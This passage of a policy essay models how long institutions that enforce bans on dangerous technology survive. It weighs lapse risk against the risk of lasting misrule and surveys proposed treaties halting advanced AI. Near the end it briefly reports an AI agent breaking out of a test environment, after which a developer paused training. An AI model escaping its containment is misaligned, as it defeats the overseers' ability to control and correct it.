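Such treaties could ease one of the problems of 1946, because no country would have to rely on a rival's inspectors. But countries would have to trust their methods for reading an AI's goals, which would need to be much better than today's. They would also have to be sure that nobody had hidden a second set of AI systems or weapons, and the Joint Chiefs' objection to a 99% guarantee would still apply.

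A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, asked what would happen if several long-lived institutions had conflicting goals. They might fight or compete indefinitely, which would make the outcome hard to predict. MacAskill's paper suggests they could remain in balance if defence were much easier than attack, but defenders' past advantages have always been temporary.

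### A permanent function or an irremovable authority?

The danger of a lapse is a reason for somebody to enforce the ban at all times, but several bodies could do so in turn. For the most dangerous technologies, there would have to be almost no gap at each handover. If the unrestrained hazard were 30% a year, ten handovers with a one-month gap in each would carry a 26% risk of disaster. At 1% a year, the risk would be 0.8%.

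AI could make such continuity easier without making the government unchangeable. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People could then replace their leaders and rewrite most laws while the AI kept enforcing the ban.

It is harder to decide whether voters should be able to repeal the ban itself. If they could, and there were a 1% chance each century that they would do so while the danger remained, there would be a 63% chance of repeal within a hundred centuries. If they could not, the authority's power over this one subject would be permanent, and voters could not correct the ban if it was badly written or end it if it was no longer necessary.

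Even an authority limited to enforcing a single ban against everyone would need enough power to defeat any state that resisted and to prevent any rival from becoming strong enough to challenge it. Treaties enforced by AI could divide this power among several countries, but each country would have to give up control of its own forces whenever it wanted to break the treaty.

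## What if the permanent institution fails or goes wrong?

An authority that guards against a catastrophe has its own hazard rate. Its members can abandon it, a war can destroy it, and its officials can turn it to other uses. Giving it no end date prevents none of this. More than two hundred international organisations have ended since 1815, only four of them because their founding treaties expired.

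### How long institutions last

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compiled the data behind those figures, which cover 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, about half of those within twenty years of their founding. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, which understates how long a typical organisation lasts because it excludes the survivors. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still working in 2015.

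In the 1940s, 29% of existing international organisations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s. Spread evenly over each decade, those shares correspond to yearly hazards of about 3.4%, 0.5% and 2%. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, identifies external shocks as a leading cause of such endings. Enforcement powers did not guarantee survival. The European Commission of the Danube had its own ships, police and courts, but it ended in 1939 after 83 years.

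Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also used a statistical model to estimate how different features of an organisation affect its risk of ending. Regional organisations in Europe were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical bodies, such as the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, had the lowest risk. Security organisations had the highest, although that result is statistically significant only if a merger or a handover to a successor counts as survival.

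An organisation's work can continue after its death if a successor takes over. In 101 of the 218 deaths, another body absorbed or replaced the organisation, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. But governments have tended not to replace security organisations, which usually ended in periods of upheaval. A body that polices a dangerous weapon would have global membership, which favours a long life, but its security mandate would make a quick replacement less likely if it died.

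A large institution is probably less likely to fail than a small one. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that states dissolve major bodies at considerably lower rates than minor ones, though it lists 21 deaths of major bodies since 1815. The effect of losing members is less clear. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, one member's exit may make no difference and several exits raise the risk of death, but the exit of a region's dominant power can prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation.

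Constitutions are a closer comparison in one respect, since their drafters usually mean them to last indefinitely. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a study of constitutions around the world, finds that only half last more than 19 years. According to an extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the hazard climbs to about 27 deaths per 1,000 a year at age fifteen, then falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. These numbers do not quite fit together, because if the hazard never rose above 27 per 1,000, half of all constitutions would last more than 25 years. It is probably safer to rely on the pattern of rise and decline than on the exact rates.

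By 2014, only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted a hundred years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), though many of the others were too young to have done so. Ginsburg and Melton credit the long life of Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814, to how easy it is to change. Their explanation counts against trying to make an institution last by forbidding amendments. But the United States constitution, which is much harder to amend, comes first in their list of the longest-lived constitutions in International IDEA's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014).

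The best evidence on whole states is *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. They list environmental damage and growing inequality among the possible reasons.

| Institutions | Sample | How the risk of ending changes with age |
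|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organisations | 561, founded 1815–2005 | High for three decades, then lower |
| Constitutions | Independent states since 1789 | Rises until about age 15, then falls slowly |
| Premodern states | Several hundred | Rises for about 200 years, then levels off |

So there is no general law that institutions grow safer or weaker as they age. The average hazard can also fall without any single organisation becoming safer, because fragile organisations end first and the survivors are less at risk, as in the earlier example of two possible worlds. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also warns that organisations over a century old began in a different era, and that their age may matter less than the circumstances of their founding.

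### How far the record applies to a world authority

A global authority with power over every state would differ from everything in these samples, in some ways that would help it last. International organisations often end because their members no longer want them, but an authority that could compel its members would not need their consent. Unlike premodern states, it would have no neighbours that could conquer it. If the AI-run institutions described earlier proved feasible, staff turnover would also matter less.

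Other differences would make it more fragile. The Universal Postal Union has few enemies, because nobody gains much by wrecking the international post. A body that stops powerful states from building the weapons they want would give many of them a reason to bring it down. It would also be most likely to break down in a great war, when those states would most want the weapons.

A record this short cannot establish the reliability that step 4 of the argument requires. Two hundred years without a lapse would rule out, at 95% confidence, only lapse rates above about 1.5% a year. Ruling out rates above 0.01% a year would take about thirty thousand years without a lapse. A lapse rate of 1% a year is reasonable for a rough calculation, since it lies between the rates for international organisations in the 1980s and the 1990s.

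### A model with lapses

The effect of lapses in enforcement depends on how often they happen, how long they last and how dangerous the world is during them. A model with two states, enforcement and lapse, can include all three factors.

- While enforcement stands, the hazard is $a$ = 0.001% a year. This is the residual hazard.
- During a lapse, the hazard is $b$ = 0.5% a year.
- Enforcement lapses at a rate of $f$ = 1% a year, so it lasts about a hundred years at a time.
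- People restore it at a rate of $g$ = 10% a year, so a lapse usually lasts about ten years.

Let $T_E$ be the expected number of years until catastrophe when enforcement is standing, and $T_L$ the expected number when it has lapsed. Each is the average wait for the next event, plus the expected time that remains if that event is a switch to the other state:

$$T_E = \frac{1 + f\,T_L}{a+f}, \qquad T_L = \frac{1 + g\,T_E}{b+g}.$$

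Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$T_E = \frac{b+f+g}{ab+ag+bf}.$$

With the numbers above, expected survival is about 2,250 years. It would be 100,000 years if enforcement never lapsed, and 200 years with no institution. The chance of surviving a thousand years is about 64%, compared with 0.7% without the institution. The chance of surviving ten thousand years is only 1.2%, but it would be 90% if enforcement never lapsed.

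In this model, enforcement works more than 90% of the time, but about 98% of the risk comes from lapses. A typical lapse adds as much risk as 5,000 years of working enforcement. The next table shows how expected survival changes if people improve one part of the system.

| Change | Expected survival |
|---|---|
| None | 2,250 years |
| Residual hazard ten times lower | 2,300 years |
| Enforcement lasts twice as long | 4,220 years |
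| Restoration takes half as long | 4,130 years |
| Hazard during lapses halved | 4,320 years |
| Average lapse lasts one year | 16,900 years |
| Nobody ever restores enforcement | 300 years |

Better enforcement barely improves survival, because the residual hazard is already a tiny part of the total. Restoring a failed institution quickly does nearly as much good as making it last longer, and may be easier to arrange. For instance, a treaty could name a successor organisation in advance, and member states could keep their own trained inspectors and copies of the records. Making lapses less dangerous is the third way to double survival, and the air filters, shelters and food reserves discussed earlier would keep working after an authority had collapsed.

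The last row of the table shows what happens to an institution that depends on never failing. On average, it lasts a century and the old hazard returns for good when it collapses, so humanity gains a hundred years.

### When lapses come at the worst time

The model treats lapses as random and their hazard as fixed, which overstates the institution's benefit. A war that destroyed the authority could also make states rush to build what it had banned and prevent them from agreeing on a replacement. If the average lapse lasted fifty years instead of ten, expected survival would fall from 2,250 years to about 700. If the hazard during lapses were also four times as high, at 2% a year, expected survival would be about 250 years.

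A long ban may also make its own end more dangerous. People who have lived for centuries without a technology may have no defences against it and no experience of handling it, while progress in other fields has made it cheaper to build. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, ending all controls after 325 years led to about a 50% chance of catastrophe within a year. If the hazard during lapses is 50% a year, the two-state model gives an expected survival of only about 120 years.

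That is worse than the 200 years expected without any institution, if people who had lived with the danger all along would have kept its hazard at 0.5% a year. The institution starts to shorten expected survival when the lapse hazard reaches about 11% a year. A ban that let people keep working on defences would make a lapse hazard that high much less likely.

If enforcement becomes more reliable as an institution ages, as the figures for international organisations may suggest, the average institution in the model does better than these numbers imply. But each collapse erases this benefit if the successor starts again as a new and fragile body.

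### Misrule as a catastrophe

An institution can also do harm by surviving. The economist Bryan Caplan developed this objection in a chapter on totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Totalitarian governments try to control every part of life. In the extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the main ones did not last long. Hitler ruled for less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world has been lucky.

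Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously far behind. That contact weakens their belief. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out every competing idea without falling behind. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the greatest political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the greatest technological danger.

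The Cato Institute adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet", because there would be nowhere to go. Today, refugees help to limit misrule because they escape it and because a government that drives people out loses their labour and taxes.

One reader of Caplan's post doubted that a single government would be more oppressive. He argued that a would-be world despot would have no foreign enemy, the usual excuse for seizing extraordinary powers. He also thought a constitution agreed in advance would be safer than an empire built by force. Another reader replied that governments already ignore written limits on their power, and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave.

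*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes Caplan's estimates of the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more.

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| None (Caplan's overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
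| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork. A world with one country might be the result of conquest rather than a treaty, and a conqueror is more likely to be a tyrant, so the 250-fold difference between the second and third rows doesn't measure the effect of creating a world government by treaty. It is also unclear which row fits an authority that enforces a single ban. Nearly two hundred countries might still formally exist, but their independence would restrain the authority much less if it could defeat any of them.

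80,000 Hours estimates about a 0.3% chance that someone establishes permanent rule in roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then attempts it and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of success is low partly because the rest of the world would resist. An authority that had already disarmed every possible opponent would face far less resistance. If its chance of success were 50%, the total would be about 3%.

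Caplan also thinks that people exaggerate the dangers that world government is supposed to prevent. In his Econlib post (2008), he writes that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. He warns that overblown fears of doom could become an excuse for world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He argues for moderation partly by pointing to the twentieth century, when many countries that did nothing about poverty grew rich gradually, while those that waged total war on it often starved. That comparison works poorly for existential risks, because a country that waits too long to deal with poverty can still change course, but nobody can after extinction.

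### The break-even rule

Caplan's warning therefore depends on how two risks compare. Let $q_0$ be the chance of existential catastrophe over some period without a permanent institution, and $q_1$ the chance with one. Let $m$ be the chance of misrule that the institution adds, leaving out cases in which a catastrophe comes first. If lasting misrule is as bad as extinction, a permanent institution pays only if

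$$m < q_0 - q_1.$$

If misrule would be as bad as extinction, the institution must add less risk of misrule than the risk of catastrophe it removes. If misrule would destroy half as much value as extinction, the permissible risk doubles. If misrule would be worse than extinction, which 80,000 Hours considers possible, the permissible risk is smaller.

The next table applies the rule to a thousand years. It uses the two-state model of the institution and varies only the hazard during lapses, which is also the hazard without any institution.

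| Yearly hazard without enforcement | Catastrophe without institution | Catastrophe with institution | Most misrule it could add and still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 36% | 64 percentage points |
| 0.05% | 39% | 5.3% | 34 points |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 points |
| 0.002% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.9 points |

Suppose that creating the institution raised the chance of lasting misrule from 0.1% to 25%, as Caplan's figures imply if read literally. It would then do net good in the first two rows and net harm in the other two. The break-even hazard is about 0.034% a year, or 3.3% a century. Ord's estimate for this century, one in six, is well above that. If the hazard stayed anywhere near one in six, a permanent institution would be worth creating even with that risk of misrule, but not if the hazard soon fell below 3% a century. Two people who agree about the risk of tyranny can therefore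 disagree about world government because they estimate other risks differently.

The rule is stricter than the table suggests, because having no institution is rarely the best alternative to a permanent one. If treaties, better defences or a temporary body could remove most of the risk, $q_0$ should be the chance of catastrophe under those arrangements. A permanent institution would then have less risk to remove, and even a small chance of misrule could outweigh the benefit.

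Giving the institution more power to prevent lapses can also make misrule more likely. Suppose the founders in the two-state model give the institution enough extra power to make lapses ten times rarer. Expected survival rises from 2,250 years to about 17,500. But if the extra power also brings a 0.1% yearly chance of irreversible misrule, the expected time until either disaster is only about 950 years. The extra power is worth granting only if it adds a yearly chance of misrule of less than about 0.04%, or one case in roughly 2,500 years.

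Nobody could measure a risk that small in advance. The steps that make an authority hard to destroy, such as monopolizing weapons, surveilling possible rivals and keeping security forces loyal, also make it hard to remove. Restoring a lapsed authority faster avoids much of this problem, because independent inspectors and a successor in waiting shorten lapses without giving any single body more power.

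### Why mistakes cost more when nobody can correct them

An institution can do lasting harm without becoming tyrannical, because its founders may be wrong. They might ban a technology that would have been safe or leave out a danger that nobody has thought of. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rule is seriously mistaken. If people notice and correct the mistake after thirty years, the expected time under a bad rule is six years. If the rule cannot be changed and lasts ten thousand years, the expected time is two thousand years.

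*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends markets and democratic government as the best institutions for the far future, including a future with advanced AI and settlements in space. One of its main arguments for democracy is that it allows errors to be corrected. People can remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies. The losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance to win.

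This argument requires only that voters can tell when things are going badly and vote the government out, not that they know the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib think the argument will become stronger in the far future, for two reasons. The range of possible futures will be wider, so governments will be less certain which policies are right. And without regular transfers of power, a bad policy could last much longer, for instance if medicine greatly extended a dictator's life.

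Goldstein and Salib also question whether an irremovable authority would ever arise. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, but they point out that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path to such an institution if advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies. Groups that want a binding bargain can already choose among contracts, laws and constitutional rules of different strengths and lengths, and it is unclear why they would prefer a bargain that nobody could ever undo.

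That is a good reply to someone who expects major countries to give up their independence in ordinary times. It is less convincing after a disaster or a narrow escape, when people may accept powers they would otherwise refuse. It also hardly applies to a project that gained dominance without anyone's consent.

The bigger gap is that *Liberalism Forever* does not explain how elections would stop the dangers a permanent institution is meant to prevent, such as a small group releasing a pathogen. Voters can punish a government after a recession, but not after human extinction. The paper uses Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis mainly to argue that leaders may have more to fear from well-armed citizens, and so more reason to share wealth with them. The need to correct errors is a strong argument against an authority that can't be removed, but a much weaker one against having someone enforce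 the ban.

### Stability for good institutions

The usual reply to the argument from error correction is that the means of correcting errors, such as elections, can themselves be lost and so also need protection. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that if people want liberal democracy to survive in the long run, some kinds of stability may be crucial. 80,000 Hours cites V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, which classifies about half the world's countries as autocratic and finds the world slightly less democratic than it was twenty years earlier. The typical constitution lasts about two decades.

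An institution can also be stable in some respects and open to change in others, like the one described earlier that can be changed only through approved processes such as votes. Goldstein and Salib are closer to this position than the title *Liberalism Forever* suggests. They think democracies will need major reforms once AI systems can vote, since otherwise anyone with enough computing power could create enough AI voters to form a majority. One remedy they consider is to put certain decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking, as the US Bill of Rights does.

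The remaining disagreement is whether to protect only a procedure, such as free elections, or the ban itself. If voters had a 1% chance of mistakenly repealing the ban in each century, the chance that they would do so within a hundred centuries is 63%, as calculated in the previous section. In the two-state model, a repeal need not be fatal. With a hazard of 0.5% a year during a lapse and ten years to restore the ban, each lapse has about a 4.8% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe from mistaken repeals over the hundred centuries would then be just under 5%.

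That result holds only if voters can restore the ban. They could close a reopened laboratory or confiscate a few large machines, but they could not recall a widely copied AI model or make people forget a simple recipe for a pathogen. For such dangers, a repeal could be as irreversible as the rule it replaced, and the case for putting the ban beyond voters' reach is strongest.

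## When would a temporary institution be enough?

Repealing a ban does little harm if the danger has mostly gone by then. If the hazard is falling anyway, for instance because defences are improving, an institution that lasts only through the worst years could do nearly as much good as a permanent one. The difference between them depends on how fast and how far the hazard falls, and on whether the institution slows the fall.

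### A hazard that halves every 20 years

Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years. With no institution, the total over all time is

$$H = 0.01 \times \frac{20}{\ln 2} \approx 0.289,$$

and the chance of long-run survival is $e^{-0.289}$, or 75%.

Now add an institution that removes 90% of the hazard while it stands. If it stands for ever, the total falls to 0.029 and the chance of survival rises to 97%. If it ends after 60 years, the hazard has halved three times by then. Seven-eighths of the original risk falls within those 60 years, at a tenth of its strength, and the last eighth arrives in full:

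$$H = 0.289\left(0.1\times\tfrac{7}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 0.061.$$

That gives a 94% chance of survival, so permanence adds about 3 percentage points. By the break-even rule, permanence is not worthwhile if it raises the chance of lasting misrule by more than that. A misrule risk of only 0.01% a year would add up to 3 points in about 300 years.

The first 60 years of enforcement add 19 percentage points to the chance of survival, the next 40 add about 2, and all later years combined add less than 1.

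A temporary institution's effect on survival depends on how many times the hazard halves while it lasts, not on how many years that takes. If the hazard started at 10% a year and halved every two years, the three chances of survival would be exactly the same, but the temporary institution would need to last only six years. Someone who expects the danger from AI to be severe but short can therefore favour a much briefer institution than someone who expects it to fade over a century.

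The figures also assume that neither institution breaks down. Suppose both collapse at the rate of 1% a year used earlier, and nobody replaces them. The permanent one then gives a 92% chance of survival, which is little better than the 91% from the 60-year one.

### Institutions that slow safety research

A ban on a dangerous technology may also hold back the research that would make it safe. In the next table, the cut stays at 90%, but the underlying hazard falls at different rates.

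| How the hazard falls | No institution | 60-year institution | Permanent institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 20 years throughout | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| Halves every 10 years during enforcement | 75% | 98% | 99% |
| Halves every 40 years during enforcement | 75% | 87% | 94% |
| Stops falling during enforcement | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Never falls, with or without enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the temporary institution does slightly worse than none. It lowers the hazard for 60 years, but when it ends the hazard returns to its starting level of 1% a year. The permanent institution does worse still, because it keeps the hazard at 0.1% a year forever.

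In this model, an institution that cuts the hazard tenfold but also makes each halving take ten times as long doesn't change long-run survival, because people face a tenth of the danger for ten times as long. Enforcement improves long-run survival only if it slows safety progress by a smaller factor than it cuts the hazard. In these rows, the break-even point is a halving time of 200 years.

Researchers disagree about whether a ban on advanced AI would slow safety research that much. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built human-level AI and before they release it, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing about it. If a ban stopped development earlier, they would miss this period of rapid progress. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before such a system exists.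 They argue that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes more intrusive measures.

### A small hazard that remains

The argument for permanence is based on the case in the last row of the table, where the hazard is a constant 1% a year. Neither institution gives long-run survival in this case, but the chance of surviving a century is 63% with the 60-year institution and 90% with the permanent one. Over a thousand years, the chance is less than 0.01% with the 60-year institution and 37% with the permanent one.

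In an intermediate case, which is harder to dismiss, the hazard falls as in the first model, but towards 0.01% a year instead of towards zero. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then 28% with no institution, 35% with a 60-year one and 88% with a permanent one. The permanent institution raises the chance of survival by 53 percentage points over the 60-year one, compared with 3 points in the first model.

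People deciding whether to close the institution in its sixtieth year could hardly tell which case they were in, because the underlying hazard would be 0.125% a year in one and 0.135% in the other. Most of the disagreement about permanence therefore concerns the later part of the hazard curve, which nobody can observe at that point. Over a thousand years, though, the gap is only about 11 percentage points, so someone who plans for centuries has much less reason to settle the question in advance.

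### Fixed dates, safety conditions and renewals

The founders of a temporary institution must also decide what ends it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares several conditions for ending a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. He judges each condition by whether it tracks the real danger, whether members could agree that it had been met, how much freedom it leaves them and whether earlier treaties have used it.

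A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but he gives it a low grade for tracking the danger, because the founders must choose the date when they know least. If they expect the hazard to halve every 20 years, they might set the institution to end after 60. If halving takes 40 years instead, the chance of survival is 79%, against 94% with a permanent institution. An institution designed to last for three halvings, however long they took, would run for 120 years and raise the chance to 88%.

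A known expiry date also lets developers plan ahead, and Finke warns that companies confident of expiry could spend the last years preparing to expand. If the resulting rush carried a one-off 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe with the 60-year institution in the first model would be 89% instead of 94%. Making the institution permanent would then raise that chance by 8 percentage points.

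An institution that closes once someone demonstrates safety doesn't need to guess an end date in advance, but it does need people to judge the demonstration correctly. If a yearly review had a 2% chance of wrongly declaring the danger over, the chance of at least one such mistake within fifty years would be 64%. Requiring several favorable reviews in a row helps, but less than it seems to if they all rely on the same flawed method.

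Periodic renewal lets members reconsider without having to prove anything. Its weakness is that every renewal is a chance to fail. If each carries a 10% chance of a lapse, the chance of getting through ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

A little hostility is enough to produce a 10% chance of a lapse at each renewal. If renewal needs the consent of ten states, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, it fails 9.6% of the time. To have a 90% chance of getting through ten renewals, the members would have to cut the chance of a lapse at each one to about 1%.

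How much the 35% matters depends on whether the hazard falls. Suppose an institution comes up for renewal every ten years, with a 10% chance of ending for good each time. If the hazard halves every 20 years, the chance of long-run survival is still 93%, because the institution will probably last through much of the dangerous period. If the hazard never falls, most of the protection disappears within a century.

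Longer terms require fewer renewal votes. Ten renewals cover 50 years with five-year terms and 250 years with 25-year terms. But with 25-year terms, a mistaken rule may stay in force for a generation before the next scheduled vote on it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known test of a renewal clause is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty required a conference after 25 years in force, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

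In May 1995, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty held the only renewal conference the treaty had scheduled. They extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, so it would not need renewing again. They also adopted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles.

If the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had chosen another 25-year term in 1995, the next decision would have fallen in 2020. A renewal that needed consensus might well have failed, since the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. The treaty required only a majority, which would have made failure much less likely. Indefinite extension removed the risk, but it also meant that members without nuclear weapons could no longer press the nuclear powers to give up their arsenals by threatening to let the treaty expire.

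Members could still leave the treaty after its extension. North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal in 1993 and then reversed it, left in 2003, although many members do not accept the withdrawal as valid. It tested a weapon in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty has lasted, but it has not stopped every state determined to build a bomb.

Other arms treaties give no sign that the stated duration decides how long a treaty lasts.

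| Treaty | Stated duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a member gave notice | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then a decision | Extended indefinitely in 1995 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
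| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 more | Extended once; Russia suspended its participation in 2023; now expired |

Both treaties in the table that began with unlimited duration ended after about thirty years. Of the three that began with fixed terms, only the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force. Five cases are too few to establish a rate of failure, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has far more members than the bilateral agreements, so one departure does it less damage.

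Finke examined eight arms and environmental agreements and found that none set a condition for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions cover only withdrawal by a dissatisfied member. An AI treaty that ended once safety was proven would be a new kind of agreement.

### What the AI proposals say about ending

Most proposed halts to advanced AI are meant to be temporary, whatever their legal wording. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement gives conditions for lifting the ban but no date, and it does not specify who would declare that scientists agree.

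The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is also meant to end, although its duration is unlimited. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a successful record in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored AI project. Governments might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. These conditions appear in the discussion of the treaty, not in its articles. The articles provide for a review conference every three years, but the treaty continues even if the conference reaches no agreement.

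An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can relax the restrictions by amending the treaty by consensus. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in place for as long as both stayed in the treaty. Under a renewal clause, by contrast, either could end them by refusing to renew.

Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. They accept that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but doubt it would be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. They prefer a treaty that allows a long halt, which leaders can shorten later. They also admit that the treaty may not last as long as it should. If a secret project seemed close to success, leaders might have to weigh the danger of that project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

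*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against starting with smaller steps that only preserve the option of a halt. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Bostrom notes that although Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, rather than banning it permanently.

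Finke recommends a much shorter first stage. Limits on computing power would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members accepted them, the treaty would move to a second stage, in which the limits would rise in steps as the conditions were met. If the members could not agree, they could extend the first stage by two years or let the treaty end.

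If the hazard starts at 1% and halves every 20 years, a body that lasted only those seven years would raise the chance of survival from 75% to just 79%. If the hazard starts at 10% and halves every two years, the same body would raise it from 75% to 95%. Finke's plan is therefore a reasonable bet on fast progress, but its default is to end the limits if there is disagreement, which is risky if progress is slow.

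The two treaties also differ on withdrawal. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice so that inspectors can oversee the departure, which protects the remaining members from the one that leaves. Finke suggests four months to protect all members from outsiders. He worries that a country outside the treaty could suddenly catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The choice depends on how many capable states stay out, and Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if they all joined.

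AI companies have begun to propose limits too. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding "at maximum speed for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). On 30 November the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

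These limits would change rather than expire. They could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. OpenAI offers its own conduct as an example. In September, after an AI agent broke out of a test environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

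Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal does set no final ceiling, but it requires proof at every step, so it could hold AI at one threshold indefinitely if nobody could supply the proof. Its strictness therefore depends almost entirely on the judges, whom the post doesn't name. Their errors would also accumulate across thresholds. If they wrongly approved a catastrophic model 1% of the time, the chance of passing ten thresholds safely would be about 90%.

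### The cost of waiting

Every year that a ban outlasts the danger has a price, and Bostrom tries to calculate it for people who are alive today. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, many from diseases that a well-aligned superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more. Launching it immediately, with a probability $x$ that it kills everyone, raises their life expectancy if

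$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

He does not recommend launching at such a risk, because waiting may lower it. Once he allows for safety progress, the best delay in most of his models is at most a few years. Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough when safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that human-level AI should be developed quickly, with a pause before full deployment.

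The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Suppose the risk of launching starts at 50% and safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. People with 40 years to live have roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, so they gain by waiting only until the launch risk reaches about 20%, which takes nine years. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival ignores ordinary deaths and compares the launch risk with the existential risk from everything else. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk is about 1%, which takes 39 years.

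Bostrom leaves the second kind of analysis out. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he originally planned to include it and may never write it. In the discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct one. The paper therefore shows that delay does substantial harm to people alive today, especially the old and the sick, but not that a short pause is best overall.

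The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how long a ban is worth extending. For 8 billion people, a 3-percentage-point higher chance of survival saves about 250 million lives in expectation, which is about as many people as die in four years. If ending a ban would bring cures for most causes of death, anyone who counts only existing people should extend it by at most a few years to gain those 3 points, while anyone who also counts future generations could accept a far longer extension.

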